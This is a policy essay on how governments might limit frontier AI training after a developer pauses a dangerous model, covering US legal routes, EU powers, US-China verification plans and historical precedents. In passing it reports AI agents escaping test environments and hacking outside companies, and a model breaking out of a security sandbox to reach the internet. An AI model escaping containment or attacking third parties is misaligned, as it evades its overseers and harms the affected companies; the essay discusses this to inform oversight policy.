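An executive order can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but can't give them new ones. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their models and tests, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, traces that requirement to the Defense Production Act. Mark and Scher doubt that the act supported it, but nobody had challenged it in court by the time President Trump revoked the order. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore stay in force as long as no company sues. The developer that asked for a limit on AI development presumably wouldn't sue, but its competitors might.

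Agency rules last longer, but no American agency has the authority to restrict frontier models in general. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan to move power generation away from coal. Limits on an industry that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars would surely count as such a matter. CAISI couldn't impose them because it is part of NIST, which can set only voluntary standards.

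Even with permission from Congress, an agency would need a long time. It would have to gather enough evidence that a court wouldn't find its rule arbitrary, and then go through these steps:

1. The White House reviews the draft for up to 90 days.
2. The public comments for 30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 for a complicated rule.
3. The agency answers the comments and writes the final version.
4. The White House reviews that version for up to another 90 days.

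The reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, not counting the time spent writing the rule. If the rule asks ten or more companies the same questions, the agency also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Some of the approval process could overlap with the reviews and comment period. The agency might need approval again whenever it changed its tests, which for AI could be several times a year.

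An agency can skip the public comments if it has good cause. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. A federal appeals court accepted the good-cause exception for a 2003 rule that let the government revoke the licences of pilots it considered a security risk. But a district court struck down the mask requirement for travellers during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because the government had misused the exception. An agency would have to show the court why it couldn't wait, and a convincing demonstration would help it do that.

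### Statutes

Congress can avoid most of these problems by writing the limit into a law and exempting it from the usual procedure. Congress can also regulate training, which none of the faster instruments clearly covers. But even after a disaster, passing a law can take months. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. The Dodd-Frank Act on banking became law in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The sceptical reader estimated that it would take four to six years to get from starting work on an AI bill to having an enforceable rule. The other reader pointed out, though, that Congress can pass emergency bills in days.

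Both can be right, because passing a law and making it work are different tasks. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents count. Khan uses that example to warn about OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which depends on tests for loss of control and self-improvement that nobody has developed. The blueprint also sets a deadline after which developers may release a model even if CAISI hasn't finished evaluating it, so an understaffed agency would let everything through. If Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, the country could have fewer enforceable limits than before.

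### Free speech

Courts can still strike down a law that violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid publication in advance. For example, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication will cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

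The best precedent for a restraint on publication is a 1979 case in which a federal district court ordered *The Progressive*, a magazine, not to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The case gives officials only slight support for keeping dangerous AI research secret, and it shows that such an order can become pointless as soon as someone else publishes similar information.

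How far the First Amendment protects AI development depends on which part of it a law restricts. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which only a machine can use. Chips aren't speech. A ban on publishing research would therefore be the hardest limit to defend. A cap on the computing power used for training should be among the easiest, and such a cap suits a wider slowdown well.

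A licence for releasing models falls somewhere in between. Courts accept licensing that touches on speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, the company can appeal and the government has to justify a refusal. If a court thought the licensing tests targeted the content of a model's output, such as information about making a virus, the government would have to prove that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without evidence that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to take the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously, but worry that loss of control may seem too abstract.

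They wrote in September 2025, before anyone had seen AI do serious damage on its own. A government lawyer can now cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although the harm was small. A judge may also have to evaluate a developer's demonstration, so records that would hold up under cross-examination are more valuable than a frightening demonstration in a secure room.

### The European Commission

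The EU has already passed a law covering general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). These powers apply to American companies that sell in the EU, whoever is president of the United States. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

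The Commission hasn't moved quickly so far. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked other companies, and by mid-October the Commission's AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations over attacks on Hugging Face and three other firms could begin in December, but on December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation, which only starts a case, would then begin more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

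The companies may also have a good defence. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development that a provider carries out before it puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The Commission could answer that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents attacked real companies. But the act defines such testing as something a provider intends to do, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test environment. The Commission has a better argument under another part of the act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them.

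If the companies win, the Commission will have little power over a model that exists only inside a laboratory. It could keep a finished model out of Europe, but not stop a rival from training one in the United States or using it there to build the next model. Even if the Commission wins, a fine may not deter a company. One with $50 billion in yearly revenue would pay at most $1.5 billion, which it might consider a reasonable price for being first.

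### Two fast cases

A developer that pauses a frontier model is unlikely to see a government act faster than the United States did in the 2008 financial crisis. On September 18, three days after Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately told leaders of Congress that the financial system was close to collapse. The House rejected a $700 billion rescue on September 29 but passed a revised version on October 3, and President Bush signed it that day, 15 days after the briefing. The Treasury began investing in banks 25 days after he signed it.

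Officials in 2008 had several advantages over a company with an alarming model. Famous firms had already failed, and people could see their savings shrinking. Treasury staff had sketched a rescue of the banks that April. When the House rejected the rescue, the stock market fell by about 7 percent in a day, which changed some members' minds. On AI, market pressure would probably work against a slowdown, because lawmakers could expect stocks to fall if they voted for one. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November 2026 elections, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

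Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown is a closer comparison, because a scientific forecast helped bring it about. On March 16, 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The prime minister announced a lockdown a week later. Most of the deaths officials feared had not yet happened, as would be the case with a dangerous AI model.

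But the epidemic kept growing as forecast. Britain had reported 55 deaths by the day of the study and 335 by the day of the announcement, and people could see what was happening in Italian hospitals. A 1984 act also let ministers restrict people's movements to control disease, and other countries had already shown what a lockdown involved. The government promised to review the restrictions after three weeks, so it wasn't asking anyone to accept them indefinitely.

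AI has no daily count of deaths to prompt governments to act, and a developer that handles its model responsibly will never produce one. But the developer can help with the lack of a remedy by bringing governments a drafted law, with an expiry date to make it easier to vote for.

### A budget for a six-month lead

Suppose a developer stops training altogether when it is 180 days ahead of its nearest rival, and wants a limit on training to take effect before the rival catches up. Of the illustrative durations below, the 240 days for rules come from the two White House reviews and the 60-day comment period, and the rest are guesses that a reader can replace.

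| Days needed for | Nothing ready | Bill drafted, but an agency must write the rules | Bill drafted, with the limit in its text | Law already passed, official must trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Briefing officials | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Drafting the bill | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | 60 | 60 | 60 | 7 |
| Rules and enforcement | 240 | 240 | 30 | 14 |
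| Total | 425 | 365 | 155 | 86 |
| Lead left | None (245 days late) | None (185 days late) | 25 | 94 |

Drafting a bill beforehand saves 60 days, but that isn't enough if the bill only tells an agency to write rules. The plan succeeds in the third case because the bill contains the limit itself and exempts it from the usual procedure. That case has 25 days to spare, but an August recess would use them up, since it usually lasts longer than that. If Congress acted as quickly as it did in 2008, the developer would have 70 days left.

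A government gets a much better result if the law is already in force when the danger appears. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly argue that governments should build flexible legal powers and expert staff now, without yet imposing heavy rules on companies. They think this would cost taxpayers some money but barely affect innovation. The June directive won't have reassured critics who fear that officials would misuse such powers.

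The budget also depends heavily on the lead. In every column, testing and briefing would use up all of a 60-day lead. With a law in place, the developer could still succeed if evaluators already inside the company needed only 15 days for the tests, which would bring the total to 56 days. If the developer slowed its training instead of stopping, officials would have longer to act, but it would also move closer to the danger it was warning them about.

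### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that this had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was doubtful about a draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

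Most of the new majority's plans don't aim to slow AI down. Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and wants to make clear that companies are liable when their systems cause harm. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, named electricity bills near data centres as a priority. Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI, but his position goes much further than that of most of his colleagues. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" could mean many different policies, so the poll is weak evidence that voters would support a limit on training.

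Trump is the main obstacle. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from his administration. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so many Republicans would have to vote against him. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could produce such a majority and that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". Trump might also change his mind, as he partly did after Mythos.

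From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and call executives to testify under oath, and they don't need the president's approval. A developer that had briefed a committee about its own model could suggest that the members ask its rivals for the same test results. This wouldn't slow anyone down, but the answers could cover the rivals' unreleased models, which the developer can't test itself.

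Democrats could also attach a limit to a bill that has to pass every year, which would make the limit more awkward for Trump to veto. But the government's spending year begins in October and the annual defence bill usually becomes law in December, while a developer that paused in February 2027 with a six-month lead would have lost it by August.

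## Getting other countries to join

Even if Congress limited AI training in time, the limit would bind only companies subject to American law. The nearest foreign rivals are Chinese, and if they kept going while American developers held back, they would still develop the dangerous capability some months later. To prevent that, the slowdown would have to become international within those months.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

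The best public measurement is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. The testers had it attack a simulated company network, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to defeat, in April. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable ones finished the attack six and seven times in ten.

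K3 did much worse at writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models wrote exploits that could run arbitrary code in an average of 20 cases, while K3 wrote none that could.

The testers didn't convert these scores into months, but the network test allows a rough estimate. K3's average is close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and its one complete success came about three months after Mythos Preview's. On that test, K3 was three to five months behind the models American companies had announced. It was further behind at writing exploits, and probably further still behind the models those companies hadn't announced.

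K3 may nevertheless be more useful to an ordinary attacker than a better American model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. No government can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Some of K3's ability may come from American models. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar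 with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if the American models refused to write exploits, since their outputs would then have contained none for K3 to learn from.

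The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the longer a pause delays China from catching up, because a Chinese company can't distill a model that only its developer can use. Suppose a Chinese developer is g months behind the American frontier when the pause starts, and the pause reduces its speed by a fraction s. It catches up after g/(1 − s) months. With a five-month gap, that is five months if Chinese progress is independent of American models, ten if the pause halves it, and twenty if the pause cuts it by three quarters. Nobody knows s, but it is probably smaller than American officials hope, because the older models stay on sale and can still be distilled.

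### Why Beijing would doubt the warning

Chinese officials would have reason to doubt an American warning that AI is too dangerous to develop quickly, because the United States is ahead and a freeze would preserve its lead. In the cheap-talk model described earlier, a sender whose bias exceeds a quarter of the scale can't convey any information, and Chinese officials could easily judge the American bias to be larger than that.

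American developers have made themselves harder to believe. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that on May 14, during Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Beijing, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could exploit loopholes in export controls and narrow the gap with American laboratories to a few months. If Anthropic asked China two months later to slow down for everyone's safety, Chinese officials would remember that report.

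Xi has already more or less described American policy in these terms. In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, he warned against stretching national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The distrust is mutual. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a paper from an American think tank, calls the two countries' goals for the world order "fundamentally at odds".

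Governments may not have the same technology in mind when they discuss AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes leading Chinese developers as less focused on artificial general intelligence and China's government as treating AI as a means to other ends. An official who mainly wants AI to improve factories may at first find a warning about superintelligence more strange than alarming.

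Better evidence would help persuade other governments, but a rival could use a full record of how the model wrote an exploit to do the same, and even the success rate alone would show that the capability is within reach. The American developer would want to share nearly everything with its own government but almost nothing with foreign governments, which have more reason to be suspicious.

### Evidence that a rival could check

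A third party could run the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American and Chinese models, but it assessed K3 together with an American agency, so Beijing is unlikely to consider it neutral. A more neutral country would be better, and the test could be designed to require much less trust. For instance, Chinese engineers could write a new program, hide several flaws in it and keep the list to themselves. The American model would then attack the program on a sealed machine that neither side controlled alone. The Chinese would learn how many of the flaws the model found and exploited, without anyone handing over the model or revealing a flaw in software that people use.

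The developer could also share results without sharing the model. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine. A developer might use them to prove that a particular model solved 20 of 41 tasks. The proof couldn't show that the tasks mattered, or that a model that solved them would be hard to control.

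Evidence from China's own models would probably be the most convincing to Chinese officials, who are unlikely to suspect a Chinese developer like Moonshot of working for Washington. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Moonshot's K3 exploited a configuration mistake during British security tests and reached the internet, without doing direct harm. Chinese researchers could rebuild that test to check the result.

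The drawback of relying on Chinese developers to reproduce the results is delay. If only the leading American model has a capability, they will not reproduce it until they have roughly caught up and the American lead is gone. This approach therefore works better for demonstrating misbehaviour, which weaker models also show, than for demonstrating hacking skill. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected that Chinese models would soon match Mythos's ability to find software flaws and pose comparable risks, so Beijing may not need much American help to notice those risks.

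Scientists could begin the preparatory work earlier. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. The talks have produced three reports on AI terminology. Shared terms matter because two governments can't agree on when to report a loss of control if they mean different things by it. After seven years of talks, the participants also know whom to call. But they can't share secrets or commit their governments, and each side will wonder what the other is learning. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) defended official talks partly because such talks offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

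### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed plan for an international slowdown. It is a year-by-year scenario of a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the two countries would start by declaring their computing power and pausing all new training runs while they negotiated. Training would then resume under a ceiling on capability that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts, use AI systems of that level to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence around 2040.

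Verification depends on tracking advanced chips. A few companies design them and a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre that the other country may audit. Most existing chips are in buildings too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who did some of the project's writing, reports its estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

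If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it and could race faster. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's newest data centres. Each might hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Alternatively, the Americans might build their data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese might build theirs in Canada, where a strike would be less likely to start a war.

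China's main incentive to join is that it is losing the AI race. The RAND game used earlier shows how much this matters if both countries race and the follower has a one-in-four chance of winning. As before, the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and racing lowers each side's payoff by c because it adds risk of catastrophe. An enforced tie gives each country an even chance of winning without the added risk.

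| Added risk from racing (c) | Leader's payoff from racing | Follower's payoff from racing | Either side's payoff from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The follower prefers the tie even if it thinks the danger is imaginary, but the leader prefers it only if c is more than 2. So if Washington offered a real tie, it wouldn't have to convince Beijing that the danger is real, but it would have to believe its own warning. If the offer locked in the American lead, Beijing would have to believe the warning too.

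In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that inspection can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the deal once its leaders or relative power have changed. Both sides would also have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, and each other not to use inspections for spying. A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for having no decision procedures. This is a serious gap because someone has to decide when to raise the ceiling, and a country that thinks it could win the race will want to raise it sooner.

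Another worry is that the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could be used for a secret AI programme. The project calculates that such a programme would have so little computing power that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about this and are still very uncertain. The project puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe.

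The most immediate problem for a developer with a paused model is that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could begin cruder checks at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. These checks would show where the chips are but not whether they are training a forbidden model, so they would support a short emergency pause better than a ten-year deal.

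### The proposed halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop development until it can proceed safely. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

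MIRI's *Summary* gives the limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer makes during training. Countries would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. They would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about twenty times the 10²⁴ limit, so no developer could legally train it again.

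The rules would also cover any group of chips as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of that size needs

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the training limit. The threshold is therefore low enough to make small-scale cheating slow. But 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers, and finding every such pair in the world is a much harder job than finding data centres with their own power stations.

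A halt is easier to police than Plan A in one respect, because inspectors who discover a large training run don't have to judge whether it is safe. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. A commenter on *AI 2040* had feared that someone would publish a learning method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that controls on giant data centres would then achieve little. Another commenter replied that if American and Chinese officials jointly supervised all this research, both governments would know about the method and could use it in secret. Plan A instead requires developers to publish their frontier research, which makes cheating easier to detect but also spreads whatever they discover.

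A government would join the halt to avoid dying in a race that someone else might win. Since nobody wins under a halt, both governments have to accept the warning, which an enforced tie would not require. The halt's proposers acknowledge that it would give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through verification. hardlyworking1 summarises the AI Futures Project's objection that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a secret project becomes more dangerous the longer the pause lasts. Kokotajlo's team nevertheless includes a halt among its alternatives and concedes that it might be better than Plan A.

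Either agreement would eventually need to include other countries that have large data centres or make parts for chips. Access to chips might persuade most of these countries to join, much as trade restrictions on non-members helped persuade countries to join the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The halt's signatories wouldn't have to enforce it against countries that stayed out, only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

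### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

Official talks hadn't come close to either plan. Trump and Xi agreed at the May summit to start new discussions of AI safety. When officials talked in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the same Reuters article. The American accusation against the six companies followed in September. The US government sees training Chinese models on the outputs of American models as theft that weakens its lead.

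On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The AI talks took place within trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so any future limit on AI might be negotiated together with tariffs.

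Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at the White House that week, along with a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House's name for the dialogue used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Beijing's used "AI". China's government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China was also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi had promoted in his July speech.

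EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has publicly explained who will staff the alert channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. This could matter a great deal if AI agents escaped an American test and broke into a Chinese bank, because a message from Washington would help only if Beijing believed that nobody had ordered the attack.

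In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either side to slowing development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

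The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after Washington had tightened limits on chip exports, and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The most specific result was that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, as Bessent reported the next day (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

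Experts disagree about how much a dialogue between the US and China should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and resembles arms control as little as possible. They also want senior officials to bring technical experts, and they think a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva had the wrong mix of the two. The Institute for Progress would use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability. The modest version is more likely to continue through the next dispute over chips. But if verification takes a year or two to build and the lead is a few months, preparation has to begin before there is an alarming model to discuss, and it doesn't commit either country to a limit.

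### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the usual example of rivals agreeing quickly. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and agreed on the text ten days later. Their governments signed the treaty on August 5, and it entered into force on October 10, which was 87 days after the talks opened. A developer with a six-month lead could wait that long for a similar agreement on AI.

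The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since October 1958, mostly without success. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva for about seven weeks and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect nuclear explosions. But new data soon suggested that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three and regarded any more as a cover for spying.

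A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water didn't need inspectors, because each country could detect such tests from outside with its own instruments. In August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty banning only these tests, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. The negotiators could finish in ten days because they worked largely from the 1962 draft and left out underground tests.

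The nearest AI equivalent to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would be a limit on the largest training runs, leaving small clusters and research into better algorithms for later. This limit would be somewhat harder to verify than the test ban, since a satellite can find a huge data centre but can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A partial limit also shifts activity to whatever it doesn't cover. After the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests than they had before, all of them underground.

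France and China refused to sign. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the existing powers' nuclear monopoly, and 14 months after the signing it tested its own bomb in the atmosphere.

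## Private warnings about the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

The American and British governments, which later signed the 1963 test ban, first heard about the atomic bomb from a few physicists, several of them refugees from Nazi Germany and its neighbours. Between 1939 and 1945, scientists sent these governments five well-known private warnings. The first two urged work on a bomb, which the governments eventually undertook. The other three asked for restraint and achieved almost nothing.

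### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In the summer of 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues feared that Germany would make a weapon from uranium. They asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt because Einstein was famous and already knew the Roosevelts, according to the FDR Library's *Einstein Letter*.

In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, dated August 2, Einstein (1939) thought a chain reaction in uranium was almost certain to come soon, but called a bomb only "conceivable—though much less certain". He thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane and have to arrive by boat. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to stay in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help raise private money for experiments. He also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

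Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on October 11, 70 days later. War had broken out in Europe, and Sachs had also waited for a personal meeting because he worried that Roosevelt might overlook or misunderstand the letter, according to the Library of Congress (2020). He read it aloud and stressed what Germany could do with such research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", then told an aide, "This requires action!"

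A government committee on uranium met ten days later. By November 1 it had recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The first money, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, came in February 1940. Szilard wanted to try for a chain reaction with about 100 tons of graphite, but he admitted to the committee's chairman in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939) that nobody could forecast with any assurance whether it would work. Einstein sent Roosevelt a second letter in March 1940 to speed up the work.

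The $6,000 may not have been a snub, since Einstein had hardly asked for more. An official who read that private donors might pay for the research could reasonably conclude that the matter wasn't urgent. Anthropic's mild draft bill of October 2026 risked giving officials the same impression.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, gave the British government a more definite warning. In autumn 1939 Peierls had published a theory of critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction, but he hadn't put numbers into it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked him around February 1940 what would happen with a lump of pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. They calculated that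 about one pound would be enough for a bomb.

In March 1940, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* told the British government that an atomic bomb would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite and that no shelter could protect large numbers of people from it. Frisch and Peierls had no information that Germany was building one, but all the theory needed was public. They argued that the best defence was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, and that Britain should start work immediately because separating enough uranium would take at least several months.

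They also acknowledged that their estimate of the critical mass relied on unconfirmed theory, and that separating a small amount of uranium would settle the question. They even warned, against their own proposal, that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, more than 100 times what Frisch and Peierls estimated. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a paper on the physics, nevertheless concludes that their analysis was fundamentally sound.

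The memorandum went to a government committee on air warfare and led to a new group of scientists, the MAUD Committee. They spent more than a year checking the idea, starting with "more skepticism than belief". In July, the MAUD Committee (1941) estimated that a bomb would need 25 pounds of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A factory costing about £5 million could make three bombs a month, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee had no way to test a bomb on a small scale, but it could build a small version of the uranium plant before anyone spent really large sums.

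Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without further permission, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. The two men didn't wait for an American review led by the physicist Arthur Compton, which arrived four weeks later and broadly agreed with the British.

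It took 19 months to get from the Birmingham calculation to Roosevelt's decision. An AI developer with a six-month lead could lose it in about a third of that time.

### Why the British case went further

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a close colleague of Bush, had wanted to put off uranium research until after the war, but specific plans for a bomb changed his mind. In September 1941 he said that he now had plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon" in front of him and that America had to make it first (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014).

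Compton's review put the critical mass of uranium between 2 and 100 kilograms. A bomber could carry either amount, so the decision was the same across that range. A developer that can't measure its model's danger exactly could similarly argue that officials don't need to settle the estimate before adopting a limit that makes sense at both the lowest and the highest plausible values.

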